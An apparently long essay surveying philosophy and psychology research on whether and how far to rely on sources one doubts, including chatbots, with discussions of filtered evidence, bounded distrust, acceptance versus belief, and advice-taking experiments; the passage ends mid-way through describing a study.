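Consulting the source must take no money, time or attention. Learning the answer must not spoil the thing you are choosing. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the case of someone deciding between a crime novel and a biography, who would be foolish to read a plot summary of the novel first. You must also know what you have learned, and Ahmed and Salow give an example in which you don't. You glance at an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions, and can tell the hand's position only to within one either way. Before looking, you are offered a bet on whether the position is odd or even, which costs 60 cents and pays $1 if you are right. A glance always leaves three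 candidates, two of which have the wrong parity, so if you look, you will bet on the losing side every time. It is disputed whether a glance works like that, and Ahmed and Salow claim only that this account of it isn't obviously wrong.

Two further conditions matter more for the people in this report. One is that you can put a number on the source's reliability. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that the theorem can fail for people with imprecise beliefs, under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide. Suppose you give a horse an 80% chance of winning, and know only that a tipster is right between 40% and 90% of the time. If he picks against your horse, its chance could now be anything from 31% to 86%. A cautious person who judges a bet by its worst case would then turn down a bet they would have accepted before the tip. By the same worst-case standard,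 applied beforehand, they would have done better not to hear it. Many people who say a chatbot is "sometimes wrong" may be in that position, since they could not say how often.

Schwarz points out that Good's proof also assumes you will give the source the weight it deserves once you have heard it. Someone who knows that a friend's guess deserves 20% weight, but who will move halfway toward it anyway, raises their typical error from 100 km to 112 km by asking. That person would do better to guess without asking, even though the advice is free.

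### Sources that choose what to tell you

So far the source has been trying to give its best answer, but many distrusted sources don't. Pritchard's car salesman, for example, may say only true things while leaving out facts that would put you off buying.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a "clever arguer" who is paid to persuade you that a certain box contains a diamond. He must tell the truth, but he can leave things out. He tells you that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds really are more likely to have blue stamps. If you update on each true statement in turn, he can make you believe whatever he likes.

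Yudkowsky's answer is that what you learn is more than the fact. You also learn that this speaker, with his particular way of choosing what to report, chose to report it. His example is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The right conclusion depends on how they picked those flips:

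- If they settled on those three before looking, the chance that the coin favours heads is 89%.
- If they report three heads whenever there are at least three to report, it is 59%.
- If they report every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and it is 6%.

A listener who knows the speaker's rule for choosing which facts to report can correct for it completely, but most listeners have to guess how hard the speaker looked for favourable facts and how many there were to find.

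The fact that an advocate has finished arguing is also evidence. Replying to readers, Yudkowsky argued that your belief should start at 50%, rise with each good point a clever arguer makes, and drop sharply when he reaches his conclusion, because you then know he has nothing more to add. One reader observed that if lightning struck the arguer after his first sentence, your belief should end up about where it started. A weak case can count against an advocate's side if the advocate had every reason and opportunity to make a strong one.

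Yudkowsky's earlier essay *The Bottom Line* goes further, arguing that a paid advocate's conclusion is evidence only of who paid the most. The pseudonymous blogger dkl9 (2023) objects in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that it is hard to make a convincing case for something false. If a good advocate can make a convincing case 90% of the time when a claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false, hearing one should raise your confidence in the claim from 50% to 60%. The two positions are compatible if the conclusion is evidence of who paid and the quality of the argument is weak evidence of whether the claim is true, with its strength depending on how easily you are convinced.

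Two advocates on opposite sides are much better than one, since each has a motive to bring out what the other omits. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes this as the theory behind courtrooms, and warns that it works less well for questions with more than two sides. It also warns against ignoring everything an opponent says because they select their evidence. If you already know a dispute well, you know your own side's best points, and an inconvenient fact from the other side still counts as evidence. The danger of being misled is greatest when you hear only one side of an unfamiliar subject, as people asking for an introduction usually do.

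### Bounded distrust

People who read a newspaper they dislike seldom know how it chooses stories, but they may know what it would never do. The blogger Scott Alexander bases his account of biased sources on this idea in *Bounded Distrust*. He is a liberal who does not trust Fox News, but he would believe its report of a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium with live footage of people running, because Fox slants its coverage but does not invent shootings. In his view, every biased source will mislead in some ways that carry little risk and avoid others for fear of a scandal, and a reader who knows which are which can learn a good deal from it.

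Under Bayes' rule, the weight a report deserves depends on how often the source would make that particular claim if it were false. Suppose the chance of a shooting at a given stadium today is one in 100,000, and a channel would certainly report a real shooting but would invent one on one day in a million. A report then makes the shooting about 91% likely. If the channel invented one every thousand days, the same report would make the shooting about 1% likely. The calculation does not use the channel's general reputation for fairness.

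Alexander applies the method to the other side of American politics, using a *Washington Post* article that suggests Abraham Lincoln admired Karl Marx. He thinks the article is misleading, though most of its statements are literally true. For instance, it mentions Marx's letters to Lincoln but not that presidents get thousands of letters they never read. A conservative who noticed this could still believe the *Post* when it reported that nobody rigged the 2020 election, because every major institution had examined that claim, while hardly anyone had examined the one about Lincoln.

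He extends the argument to scientists. He thinks they sometimes discourage research whose results they would dislike, but rarely put their names to a flatly false statement. Climatologists' joint declaration that humans are warming the planet is therefore good evidence for that claim, even for a reader who thinks the profession is politically biased.

Alexander describes knowing where the lines are as a hard skill that some people lack, and admits that relying on it is "playing with fire". He gives examples but no test of how often readers who use the method get things right. In one discouraging example, he and the writer Alexandros Marinos agreed that the headline results of studies of ivermectin, a drug some people took for COVID, favoured the drug, that experts thought it did not work, and that experts are sometimes biased. Alexander still believed that it probably didn't work, and Marinos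 that it probably did.

In *On Bounded Distrust*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the central idea and calls knowing which claims to trust from which sources a vital life skill. But he thinks it is harder than Alexander suggests and often "anti-inductive", meaning that a pattern tends to stop holding once people rely on it. For example, if audiences come to believe any live footage, faking it becomes more rewarding.

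Alexander suggests that people who can't tell which of a biased source's claims to believe may be safer distrusting everything than believing everything. But someone who rejected every report from such a source could end up unable to confirm basic facts. They could instead ask a better-informed friend which claims to believe, though they would then need to know how far to trust the friend.

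## Is it inconsistent to use an answer you do not believe?

Bayes' rule gives even a poor source some weight, so it is consistent to doubt a source and still let it move you. But people often go further. A student who copies a half-doubted answer into an assignment has used all of it, and a critic could accuse the student of incoherence on these grounds:

- You think the chatbot is unreliable.
- You have no grounds for this claim except the chatbot's answer.
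- You act on the claim anyway.

The critic concludes that you are treating something as true when, by your own account, you have no good reason to think so. This conclusion depends on three assumptions, each of which is sometimes false: that doubt about the chatbot carries over to each of its claims, that its answer alone is never a good enough reason to think something is true, and that acting on a claim means believing it.

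### Doubting a source without doubting each claim

The logician D. C. Makinson described the *preface paradox* in 1965. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, he took it from a 1952 mathematics textbook in which Raymond Wilder apologised in the preface for the book's errors. Wilder presumably believed every statement in the book, but also believed that at least one was false. Both attitudes seem reasonable (a 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections), yet his beliefs could not all be true.

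Suppose a book or a long chatbot conversation contains 100 claims, each 95% likely to be true, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 100 are true is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A reader should therefore be 95% sure of each claim and about 99.4% sure at least one is false.

This is a paradox only if anyone who rationally believes two things separately can rationally believe both together. The philosopher Henry Kyburg rejected that principle in 1961, and probability gives a reason to agree with him. In *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, Dellsén considers someone who believes whatever is more than 90% likely. That person can believe each of two independent claims that are 94% likely, but not both together, because the chance that both are true is only 88%.

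Mark Kaplan keeps the principle and holds that an author should be prepared to believe her book has no errors. David Christensen objects that she should then also believe she has been amazingly lucky. If she thinks error-free books win a lucrative prize, and she would spend the money on a sports car, then on Kaplan's view she should expect to be driving one soon.

Kyburg's position doesn't justify accepting a short answer whose claims contradict each other. If three claims cannot all be true, their average probability is at most two-thirds, whereas 100 claims that cannot all be true can still average 99%. His position also doesn't justify relying on a conclusion that needs many claims to be true at once. A plan that depends on 14 independent claims, each 95% likely, has a 49% chance that all of them are true.

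The defence also weakens when errors cluster. Suppose the 100 claims came in 20 answers of five claims each. If errors are independent, finding a mistake in an answer still leaves each of the other four claims 95% likely to be true. But suppose all five mistakes are in one answer, because the chatbot confused two people with the same name. The chatbot is still right 95% of the time overall, but someone who finds one mistake in that answer should discard the rest of it, however well the claims fit together.

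The defence fails for claims of a kind the source is known to get wrong. If ten of the 100 claims are references and all five mistakes are among them, half the references are wrong and the other 90 claims are all correct. A student who copies a reference from a chatbot without checking it, knowing that the chatbot invents references, has a reason to doubt that particular reference.

Readers can cope with errors if they know where the errors are. In *The Emperor of All Maladies*, a history of cancer, Siddhartha Mukherjee warns that he has used some false names and deliberately confused some identities to protect people's privacy. Readers can still learn the history from the book, because they know which details to doubt.

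### Accepting a claim without believing it

A chatbot's answer can be reliable enough for one action but not for another. If you gain G by acting on a true claim and lose L by acting on a false one, acting is worthwhile when the claim's probability of being true is above L ÷ (G + L). That threshold is 50% when the gain and the loss are equal, and 90% when the loss is nine times the gain. An answer that is 60% likely to be right can be good enough for choosing a café but far too uncertain for choosing a dose of medicine.

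People also treat claims as settled when they are not sure of them. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen analysed this in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). As Dellsén explains, Cohen thought that believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true, while *accepting* it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise in a particular context, whether or not it feels true.

Belief is largely involuntary, but people can choose what to accept. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent in court, but not when deciding whether to take the case. Acceptance doesn't require much confidence. Dellsén's example is a well-known philosophy paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which lists them "in the order of degree of belief in the central thesis". Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable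 to accept a claim in one setting and not in another, and that this differs from pretending.

This is one defence of a student who builds a first draft on a half-doubted answer, but it has conditions. Dellsén points out that acceptance requires a policy, so someone who merely happens to act as if a claim were true has not accepted it. A student who pastes in an answer because it is late and the deadline is near probably has no such policy.

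Accepting a claim also brings obligations. Dellsén argues that the claims a person accepts in order to explain something should be consistent, and that the person should be prepared to accept what follows from them. On this view, a historian can accept every claim in her book while believing that it contains a mistake, but she must answer a critic who derives something absurd from those claims. Someone who presents a chatbot's explanation as their own has the same duty.

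It may also be hard to keep acceptance and belief apart. Soter proposes in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* that people accept a claim they don't believe by blocking the usual effects of their beliefs on thought and action, with the same mental mechanisms they use to regulate emotions. If so, acceptance probably takes effort, and that effort can lapse. Dellsén notes that people tend to believe what they accept, so someone who assumes a claim in order to write a draft could come to believe it.

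### Leads and justifications

You can often use a doubtful answer without believing or accepting it. The answer can be a *lead*, which helps you decide where to look. A *justification* is your reason for thinking that a claim is true, and it can come from another source. If a chatbot names a court case and a lawyer finds it in the official records, the records justify what the lawyer then believes about the case, so the chatbot's unreliability no longer matters to that belief.

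A lead can be worth checking even if it is probably wrong. Suppose a chatbot's suggestion takes two minutes to check, has a 30% chance of being right, and would save a half-hour search if it is. Checking it saves nine minutes of searching on average. But checking won't reveal what the chatbot left out, so a person who follows only its leads may miss a better one.

The danger is that people start to treat an unchecked lead as a justification. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "epistemia" for a state in which plausibility replaces justification and people feel they have an answer without having done the work of judging it.

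The check also has to be independent of the source, because a fluent explanation of a wrong answer can be just as wrong. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied people judging whether an AI tool had extracted data correctly from documents. People judged faster with the relevant passages than with the full text, and about as accurately. Explanations written by a language model were also quick to use, but they made people less likely to notice errors.

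### Believing against your own judgement

The charge of incoherence is strongest against someone who believes the chatbot's answer outright while thinking they have no good grounds for it. Philosophers call this *epistemic akrasia*, from the Greek for weakness of will. *Is Religion a Form of Epistemic Akrasia?* quotes the philosopher Sophie Horowitz's definition, in which an akratic person "believes something that she believes is unsupported by her evidence". The psychologist Jane Risen has argued that people sometimes notice that an intuition is mistaken but don't correct it.

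In Horowitz's best-known example, a detective called Sam works late on a jewel theft and correctly concludes that the evidence points to Lucy. A colleague then reminds him that his late-night reasoning is usually sloppy. Sam could still believe that Lucy is the thief while believing that his evidence probably doesn't show it. Horowitz finds this irrational, partly because Sam would have to think he had reached the truth by luck.

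Others think such a combination can be rational. Lasonen-Aarnio argues that if rational people believe what their evidence supports, and evidence can be misleading about what it supports, then following the evidence will sometimes produce akrasia. In *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022), Christensen argues that some akratic beliefs are rational, and that typical akratic beliefs are irrational for reasons other than the mismatch itself.

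These arguments are of limited help to the chatbot user. Sam's evidence does point to Lucy. A user whose only evidence is a chatbot's answer is in a similar position only if the chatbot is better than the user thinks. That might be so if the user formed a low opinion of chatbots years ago and never revised it. If the chatbot is as bad as the user thinks, its answer gives little support to the user's belief, and the user should hold that belief less firmly.

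### Trusting and merely relying

"I don't trust it, but I use it" can sound contradictory because "trust" has several meanings. The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trusting people means relying on their goodwill towards us, so a person can betray our trust, whereas a device we rely on can only disappoint us. Someone who thinks a chatbot has no goodwill can still rely on it without contradiction, as they might rely on a map.

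Pritchard, who draws on Baier, argues that a chatbot deserves neither kind of trust. To trust an informant as a person, he says, you must at least be able to assume that they believe what they tell you. He thinks generative AI is more like a thermometer than a liar, because it doesn't understand its own output.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that people don't treat chatbots like thermometers. They argue with the answers, and they take a chatbot's admission of error as a correction. This is a fair description of people's behaviour, but it doesn't show that chatbots believe anything. Pritchard attributes such behaviour to the ELIZA effect, the tendency to read thought and understanding into humanlike output.

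Pritchard's argument against trusting a chatbot, even in the way we trust a device, depends on the difference between reliability and *safety*. A reliable device usually works, while a safe one could not easily have failed. He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump. It is reliable but unsafe, and he thinks nobody should trust it.

He argues that knowledge requires safety too. If you hold a ticket in a national lottery, your belief that it will lose is almost certainly true, but you don't know that it will, because it would win if a few balls fell differently. You can know that it lost by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes care to print the right numbers.

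Pritchard thinks chatbots are like the parachute. They usually give accurate answers because their training leads them to imitate expert ones, but they also invent facts and sources, and they usually retract these inventions as soon as a user objects. He takes this as a sign that chatbots are indifferent to truth, so even a correct answer could easily have been false. He concludes that people cannot gain knowledge by believing something only because a chatbot produced it, though they can gain it with a chatbot's help if they check its answers or have independent support for them.

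The best reply is that people can sensibly act on things they don't know. You don't know that your lottery ticket will lose, but you would be foolish to spend money as if it will win. Probability and stakes also seem to explain the parachute case, because a 1% chance of death is far too high for most jumpers. A jumper should choose a fragile parachute that opens 99.99% of the time over a sturdy one that fails once in 100 jumps because of a packing error. Pritchard's argument is a good reason not to claim knowledge on a chatbot's authority, but a weaker reason not to rely on the chatbot.

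Safety may also vary with the question. A newspaper that makes mistakes in its gossip column can still be a safe source of lottery results, and a chatbot that invents obscure references could hardly get the capital of France wrong. Pritchard can answer that chatbots go wrong in surprising ways, so users can't tell which answers are safe. Whether users can tell is partly an empirical question, and the answer will change as chatbots do. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) asks when a user has adequate grounds to rely on an output, verify it, contest it or withhold reliance, which is more useful than asking whether chatbots are trustworthy in general.

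### Deferring to a source that doubts itself

Some sources are unsure how reliable they are. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call such experts "modest" and ask what it means to defer to one. The simplest rule is to adopt the expert's opinions once you learn them. But suppose you assume that a certain woman is the best-informed person in the room, and she is only 70% sure of that herself. If you adopted all her opinions, you would be only 70% sure of something you had just assumed.

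Philosophers have repaired the rule by having people adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this version is too weak. Suppose a coin has landed, and whichever side is up, the expert is 80% confident that it is the other one. If she learned that she was the expert, she could work out which side was up, because the expert always favors the wrong one. The repaired rule therefore lets you defer to someone you know to be wrong.

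By their own standard, you defer to an expert if you would rather let her opinions settle any decision than decide for yourself. Suppose you think a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails. The expert will be 90% confident of heads if it lands heads, and 80% confident of tails if it lands tails. She is unsure of herself, but she leans the right way in both cases. If you let her choose your side in a $1 bet at even money, you will always win, whereas by guessing you would break even on average.

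Dorst and colleagues prove that this standard is equivalent to a rule about estimates. For any quantity, if you learn that the expert's estimate is at least some number, your own should then be at least that high. The rule is also equivalent to expecting her estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure.

You can think the expert is overconfident and still meet a version of this standard that is limited to one subject. The blog post *local trust*, which explains the paper, gives the example of Alice, a weather forecaster. You think there is a 40% chance of rain. If you learn that Alice says 75%, you will go up to only 70%, because she tends to overstate at that level. But if you learn only that she is at least 75% confident, which includes the times when she is certain, you will go up to 75%. You would therefore rather bet using her forecasts than your own 40%, whatever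 the stakes. You would do even better by correcting her forecasts first.

A chatbot's answers can be useful even if its stated confidence is too high. Suppose it claims 99% confidence in every answer to a yes-or-no question but is right 80% of the time, while you would be guessing. At even money, you would do better betting on its answers than on your own. But a bet that wins $1 if the answer is right and loses $10 if it is wrong looks good if you trust the 99%, and it loses $1.20 on average because the chatbot is right only 80% of the time. You can still use its answers if you treat its 99% as 80% when deciding whether to bet.

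### Checking a source you trust

People can use a source without trusting it, and they may also check one they trust. In Pyae's survey of frequent chatbot users, 67% said they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, and 37% agreed that they generally trust its answers. Some described both trusting and checking, including one who wrote that they usually trust a chatbot when they have given it all the necessary data, but always check the response.

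Pyae compares this kind of checking to proofreading, which careful writers do whether or not they expect to find a mistake. On this account, someone can trust a chatbot and still follow Pritchard's advice to check it.

Pyae found a near-zero correlation between trust and checking, but people who trust chatbots more may still check them slightly less. When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same response to every scaled question, the correlation was −.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −.28 to .04.

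People report checking some kinds of output more than others. When Pyae asked which kinds they always verify, 68% chose factual content, 52% chose numbers and 37% chose creative ideas. It makes sense to check creative ideas least, because an idea can be useful without being true.

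## How much weight do people give to advice they think is poor?

A person who doubts a source should usually still move a little toward its answer, by an amount that depends on how its mistakes compare with their own. Judge-advisor experiments measure how far people actually move. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 129 separate samples, covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 39% of the way toward the advice.

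### What a poor label changes

In some of these experiments, researchers described the adviser as an expert or presented the average of many people's answers. In others, they called the adviser a novice or simply another participant. People moved 48% of the way toward the advice when the description suggested high quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 32% when it suggested low quality.

The label was the only factor that predicted the overall weight once Bailey and colleagues had allowed for the others. The age of the participants, the proportion of women, and how individualist their country was made no detectable difference. (They could not include the advice's real accuracy in this comparison, because they could code it for only 35% of the results.)

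Describing an adviser as poor, instead of giving a neutral description, lowers the weight people give the advice by only 5 percentage points, or about a seventh. Someone who guessed 600 km and heard 2,100 km would typically end up at 1,155 km if the adviser was described neutrally and 1,080 km if the adviser was described as poor.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The low-quality average comes from 38 results in 24 samples, and the three averages come partly from different experiments with different tasks. Adjusting for possible unpublished studies lowers the averages to 29%, 36% and 41%. In the main statistical model, the difference between low and neutral advisers was barely significant (p = .037), and Bailey and colleagues treat the two as equivalent in their interpretation.

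They suggest that people treat an average adviser much like a bad one because the risk of bad advice matters more to them than the chance of good advice. If so, the 37% for neutral advisers already reflects a good deal of doubt, and labelling an adviser poor adds little more. Politeness may also lead people to give poor advice more weight. Løhre and Halkjelsvik describe a 1997 experiment by Harvey and Fischer in which even experienced participants moved somewhat toward novices' advice, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help.

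People may also be right to move their estimates toward advice labelled as poor, because even a novice's guess about the rent of a flat contains some information. The next section covers studies in which researchers told people that a number was useless.

### Is a third of the way too far?

Whether 32% is too much depends on how bad the adviser is. The formula for the best weight gives the following results for someone whose own guesses typically miss by 100 km, if neither person's guesses lean in one direction and their mistakes are independent:

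| Adviser's typical error | Best weight | Your error at the best weight | Your error at 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 80% | 45 km | 70 km |
| 100 km | 50% | 71 km | 75 km |
| 150 km | 31% | 83 km | 83 km |
| 200 km | 20% | 89 km | 93 km |
| 300 km | 10% | 95 km | 118 km |

Moving 32% of the way toward an adviser's estimate is about right if their errors are one and a half times yours, and it is better than ignoring them until their errors reach about 2.3 times yours. That limit is lower if you and the adviser tend to make the same mistakes. If your errors correlate at 0.5, giving 32% weight to an adviser who typically misses by 200 km raises your typical error from 100 km to 114 km.

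The same formula suggests that people undervalue good advisers. An adviser who is twice as accurate as you should get 80% of the weight, but the "high-quality" advisers in the experiments got 48%. Some of those advisers were averages of many people's answers. Løhre and Halkjelsvik point out that if you and four others are equally good and independent, the average of the other four should get 80%. But according to Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them.

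Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, measured how much weight people gave to advisers whose accuracy the researchers controlled. In the first experiment, 46 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an artificial adviser's answer, and could then revise their own. Each person did 54 rounds with each of seven advisers and saw the right answer after every round. On average, people moved 36% of the way toward the adviser's answer. They gave an adviser that was right 20 percentage points more often than they were only about 6 points more weight than one as accurate as themselves, when the best use of the advice would have been to give it about 17 points more.

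With an adviser less accurate than themselves, participants did no worse than they had done alone, and came within about 1 point of the best accuracy they could have achieved. With a more accurate adviser, they fell 12 points short of the best they could have achieved. In a second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants each adviser's accuracy in advance, and they still made the same kinds of mistake.

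These results offer only limited reassurance about poor advice. The worse adviser was correct about 20 percentage points less often than the participant, a moderate gap. No adviser in the experiment invented answers, and people who read a chatbot's reply rarely find out right away whether it was correct.

### Why people favour their own estimates

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), participants gave good advice more weight than poor advice but discounted both, according to Yaniv. One of the paper's two central ideas is egocentric discounting, which means giving your own opinion more weight than its accuracy warrants. The other is that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

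In Yaniv's later experiment on historical dates, the advisers were other students. They were slightly more accurate than the participants, with an average error of 50 years against 56. Yet 28 of the 30 participants gave the advice less than half the weight, and the average weight was 27%. Yaniv also calculated the weight that would have brought each answer closest to the true date, which averaged 44%.

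Participants got most of the benefit of a second opinion even though they discounted it. Their errors fell by a fifth, and Yaniv calculated that moving another 17 points toward the advice would have reduced them by only a further 3% to 6%.

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own answer but not those behind the adviser's. Consistent with this, students who knew less about the dates, and who presumably had fewer reasons to recall, gave the advice a weight of 33%, while those who knew more gave it 20%.

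Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. In the first of four experiments, 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each of their answers beside someone else's. On the sixth question, the researchers labeled an arbitrary number as the participant's own answer and the participant's real answer as another person's. About three-quarters of the participants did not notice the switch.

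In all four experiments, participants leaned toward whichever number they believed was theirs, even when the "advice" was the number they had reasons for. This counts against the idea that people stick to their answers because they know the reasons for them. Participants might still have invented reasons on the spot for the answer falsely presented as theirs, but time pressure, which should make that harder, did not weaken the effect.

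Another explanation for why people discount advice is that they overrate their own ability. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes (2011) compared people revising their own estimate after seeing someone else's with people combining two other people's estimates. Both groups had the same feedback about past accuracy, but those revising often ignored the advice, while those combining averaged the two estimates. According to Trouche and colleagues, Soll and Mannes also found that people overrated themselves, but that this could not explain all of the discounting.

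A third possibility is anchoring, in which a person's first estimate pulls their final one toward it. Trouche and colleagues doubt this, because anchoring usually fades quickly, while people still discount advice after doing several other tasks in between. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, Wang and Du (2018) attribute discounting to confidence in oneself combined with lack of trust in the adviser. When they lowered participants' confidence or raised their trust, participants took more of the advice. These explanations are compatible, as *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* notes of anchoring and unequal access to reasons.

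Trouche and colleagues think that none of the usual psychological explanations fits their results, and they propose an evolutionary one. Other people's interests seldom match ours exactly, so it is safer to discount what they tell us unless we have evidence that they are honest or competent. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, argues similarly that participants would earn more in the laboratory by taking more advice, but that trusting too easily can harm them elsewhere. The evolutionary explanation makes discounting look more sensible, but it is hard to test because it is compatible with almost any mental process that produces caution.

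Whatever the cause, people seem to discount advice only when they already have an opinion. Trouche and colleagues cite an experiment by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel in which people saw others' estimates before forming their own, and weighed them with little bias. Many people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject have no first estimate either, so discounting may not protect them from poor advice as it does participants who estimate first.

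### What averages hide

Many people choose either their own estimate or the adviser's instead of averaging them, so an average weight of 32% is a poor guide to what the typical person does. Soll and Larrick (2009) compared choosing with averaging, with a model that accounts for how likely a person is to identify the better estimate, how much the two people differ in accuracy, and how much their errors overlap. Averaging was often the better strategy.

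Yaniv's 450 individual answers varied widely in how far people moved toward the advice. They moved about a third of the way or less in 58% of the answers, roughly halfway in 20%, and most or all of the way in 22%. The average move, 27% of the way, describes few of these answers well.

Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, examined over 100,000 answers from 49 studies. Their model first estimates whether a person declines the advice, adopts it or compromises, then how far those who compromise move toward it. Compromise was the most common response overall. People adopted advice outright fairly rarely, and less often than they declined it. But studies and individuals varied a great deal, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. The older view that people choose one answer or the other is therefore only partly right.

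An average weight of 32% can mean that everyone moves 32% of the way toward the advice, or that 32% of people adopt it and the rest ignore it. The difference matters most when the advice is poor. If the adviser typically misses by 200 km, moving 32% of the way cuts people's typical error from 100 km to 93 km, while the split between adopting and ignoring raises it to 140 km. If the adviser is as accurate as they are, moving part of the way cuts the error to 75 km, and the split leaves it at 100 km. Adopting some answers and ignoring others helps only if people can tell which to adopt, and those who doubt a source in general often can't say which of its answers are wrong.

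How far people moved toward advice also varied by task, which the pooled averages don't show. In one sample in Bailey and colleagues' analysis, people estimating life expectancy moved 16% of the way toward the advice, and in another, people judging a car purchase moved 71%. Almost none of the variation among the 346 results came from chance differences in who took part. When researchers described advisers neutrally, people moved 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as ratings and forecasts.

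Most of the experiments also gave people advice they had not asked for, whereas people who consult a doubtful source usually choose to. Fewer than 5% of the studies examined whether being able to decline to see the advice matters. Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied a Norwegian television game show in which contestants could ask for help three times, from friends or family, from celebrities, and from app users in their home town, whose answers were averaged. The 49 contestants, who could win up to about $10,000, moved 58% of the way toward the 147 pieces of advice they received. The researchers detected no difference between the three sources, and the advice improved the contestants' answers very little.

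The high figure could be due to the high stakes, the difficult questions, the television audience, the presence of the advisers, or contestants' tendency to ask when they needed help. We cannot separate these causes using the game show, but its results are a reason not to assume that people always undervalue advice.

### Near and distant advice

The weight people give to advice can also depend on how far it is from their own estimate. Yaniv expected people to give distant advice less weight, since a very different answer suggests that one of the estimates is badly wrong. In his second experiment, students who knew more about history gave nearby advice a weight of 33% and distant advice 17%. Students who knew less showed no such decline, giving nearby advice 44% and distant advice 49%.

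Both groups may have been behaving sensibly. If you know exactly how accurate you and an adviser are, the weight you give the advice should not depend on how far it is from your own estimate. If you don't know, a surprising answer is evidence about the adviser as well as about the question, and a knowledgeable person has better grounds for concluding that the adviser is wrong.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, argued that Yaniv's three categories of near, intermediate and far were too coarse to show the whole pattern. They varied the distance more finely across six experiments and found that people gave less weight to advice that was either very close to their own initial estimate or very far from it. People who hear almost the same number they guessed often see no reason to change it.

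Advice close to people's own estimate makes them more confident in it, even if they don't change it. Someone who guesses 600 km and hears 610 km may keep the 600 and feel surer of it. If the source shares their mistakes, they may become surer of a wrong answer.

People move a smaller share of the way toward distant advice, but they move further in total. Schultze and colleagues found that the absolute change kept growing as the advice moved further away, though perhaps at a slowing rate. In Yaniv's third experiment, a computer placed the advice a set number of years from each participant's guess. The more knowledgeable participants gave a weight of 31% to advice about 18 years away and 23% to advice about 72 years away, so they moved roughly 5 years in the first case and 17 in the second. A source with wild errors can therefore move people further than one with modest errors, even though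 people discount it more.

In that experiment, half of the advice pointed toward the truth and half away from it. People gave somewhat more weight to the half that pointed toward the truth. Among the more knowledgeable, for example, intermediate advice got a weight of 33% when it pointed the right way and 23% when it pointed the wrong way. They apparently knew enough to sense which suggestions were plausible. The advice was still not useful, though, as the average error barely changed, from 65.6 to 63.4 years.

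### Advice from algorithms and chatbots

Researchers have disagreed about whether people treat advice from a machine differently from advice from a person. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described "algorithm appreciation", in which people give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. Both can be true, since people who have just seen an algorithm fail have a reason to doubt it that newcomers lack. These studies predate the chatbots that people now use every day.

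In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played a city manager who makes forecasts, such as how many organisations will apply for a grant. After a first forecast, players saw a recommendation supposedly from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers had set all the numbers in advance.

Fitting one weight to all the players' answers gives 65% for the city's system and 55% each for the personal assistant and the human expert. Averaging each player's own weights, which gives less influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast, gives 38%, 41% and 44%, so the city's system moves from highest to lowest depending on the method. The margins of error were also wide. Each source came with different forecasting tasks in a fixed order, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the label.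 It gives no good reason to think that calling a source AI changed its influence much in either direction.

When players saw both AI recommendations together, they gave 37% of the weight to the city's system, 28% to the personal assistant and 35% to their own forecast. A person can therefore discount each source and still base most of the answer on advice.

Liu and Sinchaisri also made players type a code to see the personal assistant's advice. With a four-character code and ten seconds to enter it, players obtained the advice in 51% of rounds. With ten characters and eight seconds, they obtained it in 20%, partly because more than half of the attempts failed. Twenty of the 69 players never obtained it in the ten rounds that required a code, and three obtained it every time. A source's influence thus depends on how easy it is to consult as well as on how much weight people give its answers.

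People can also rate a source highly without acting on its advice more than on anyone else's. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final analysis included 572 people, counting the human advisers.

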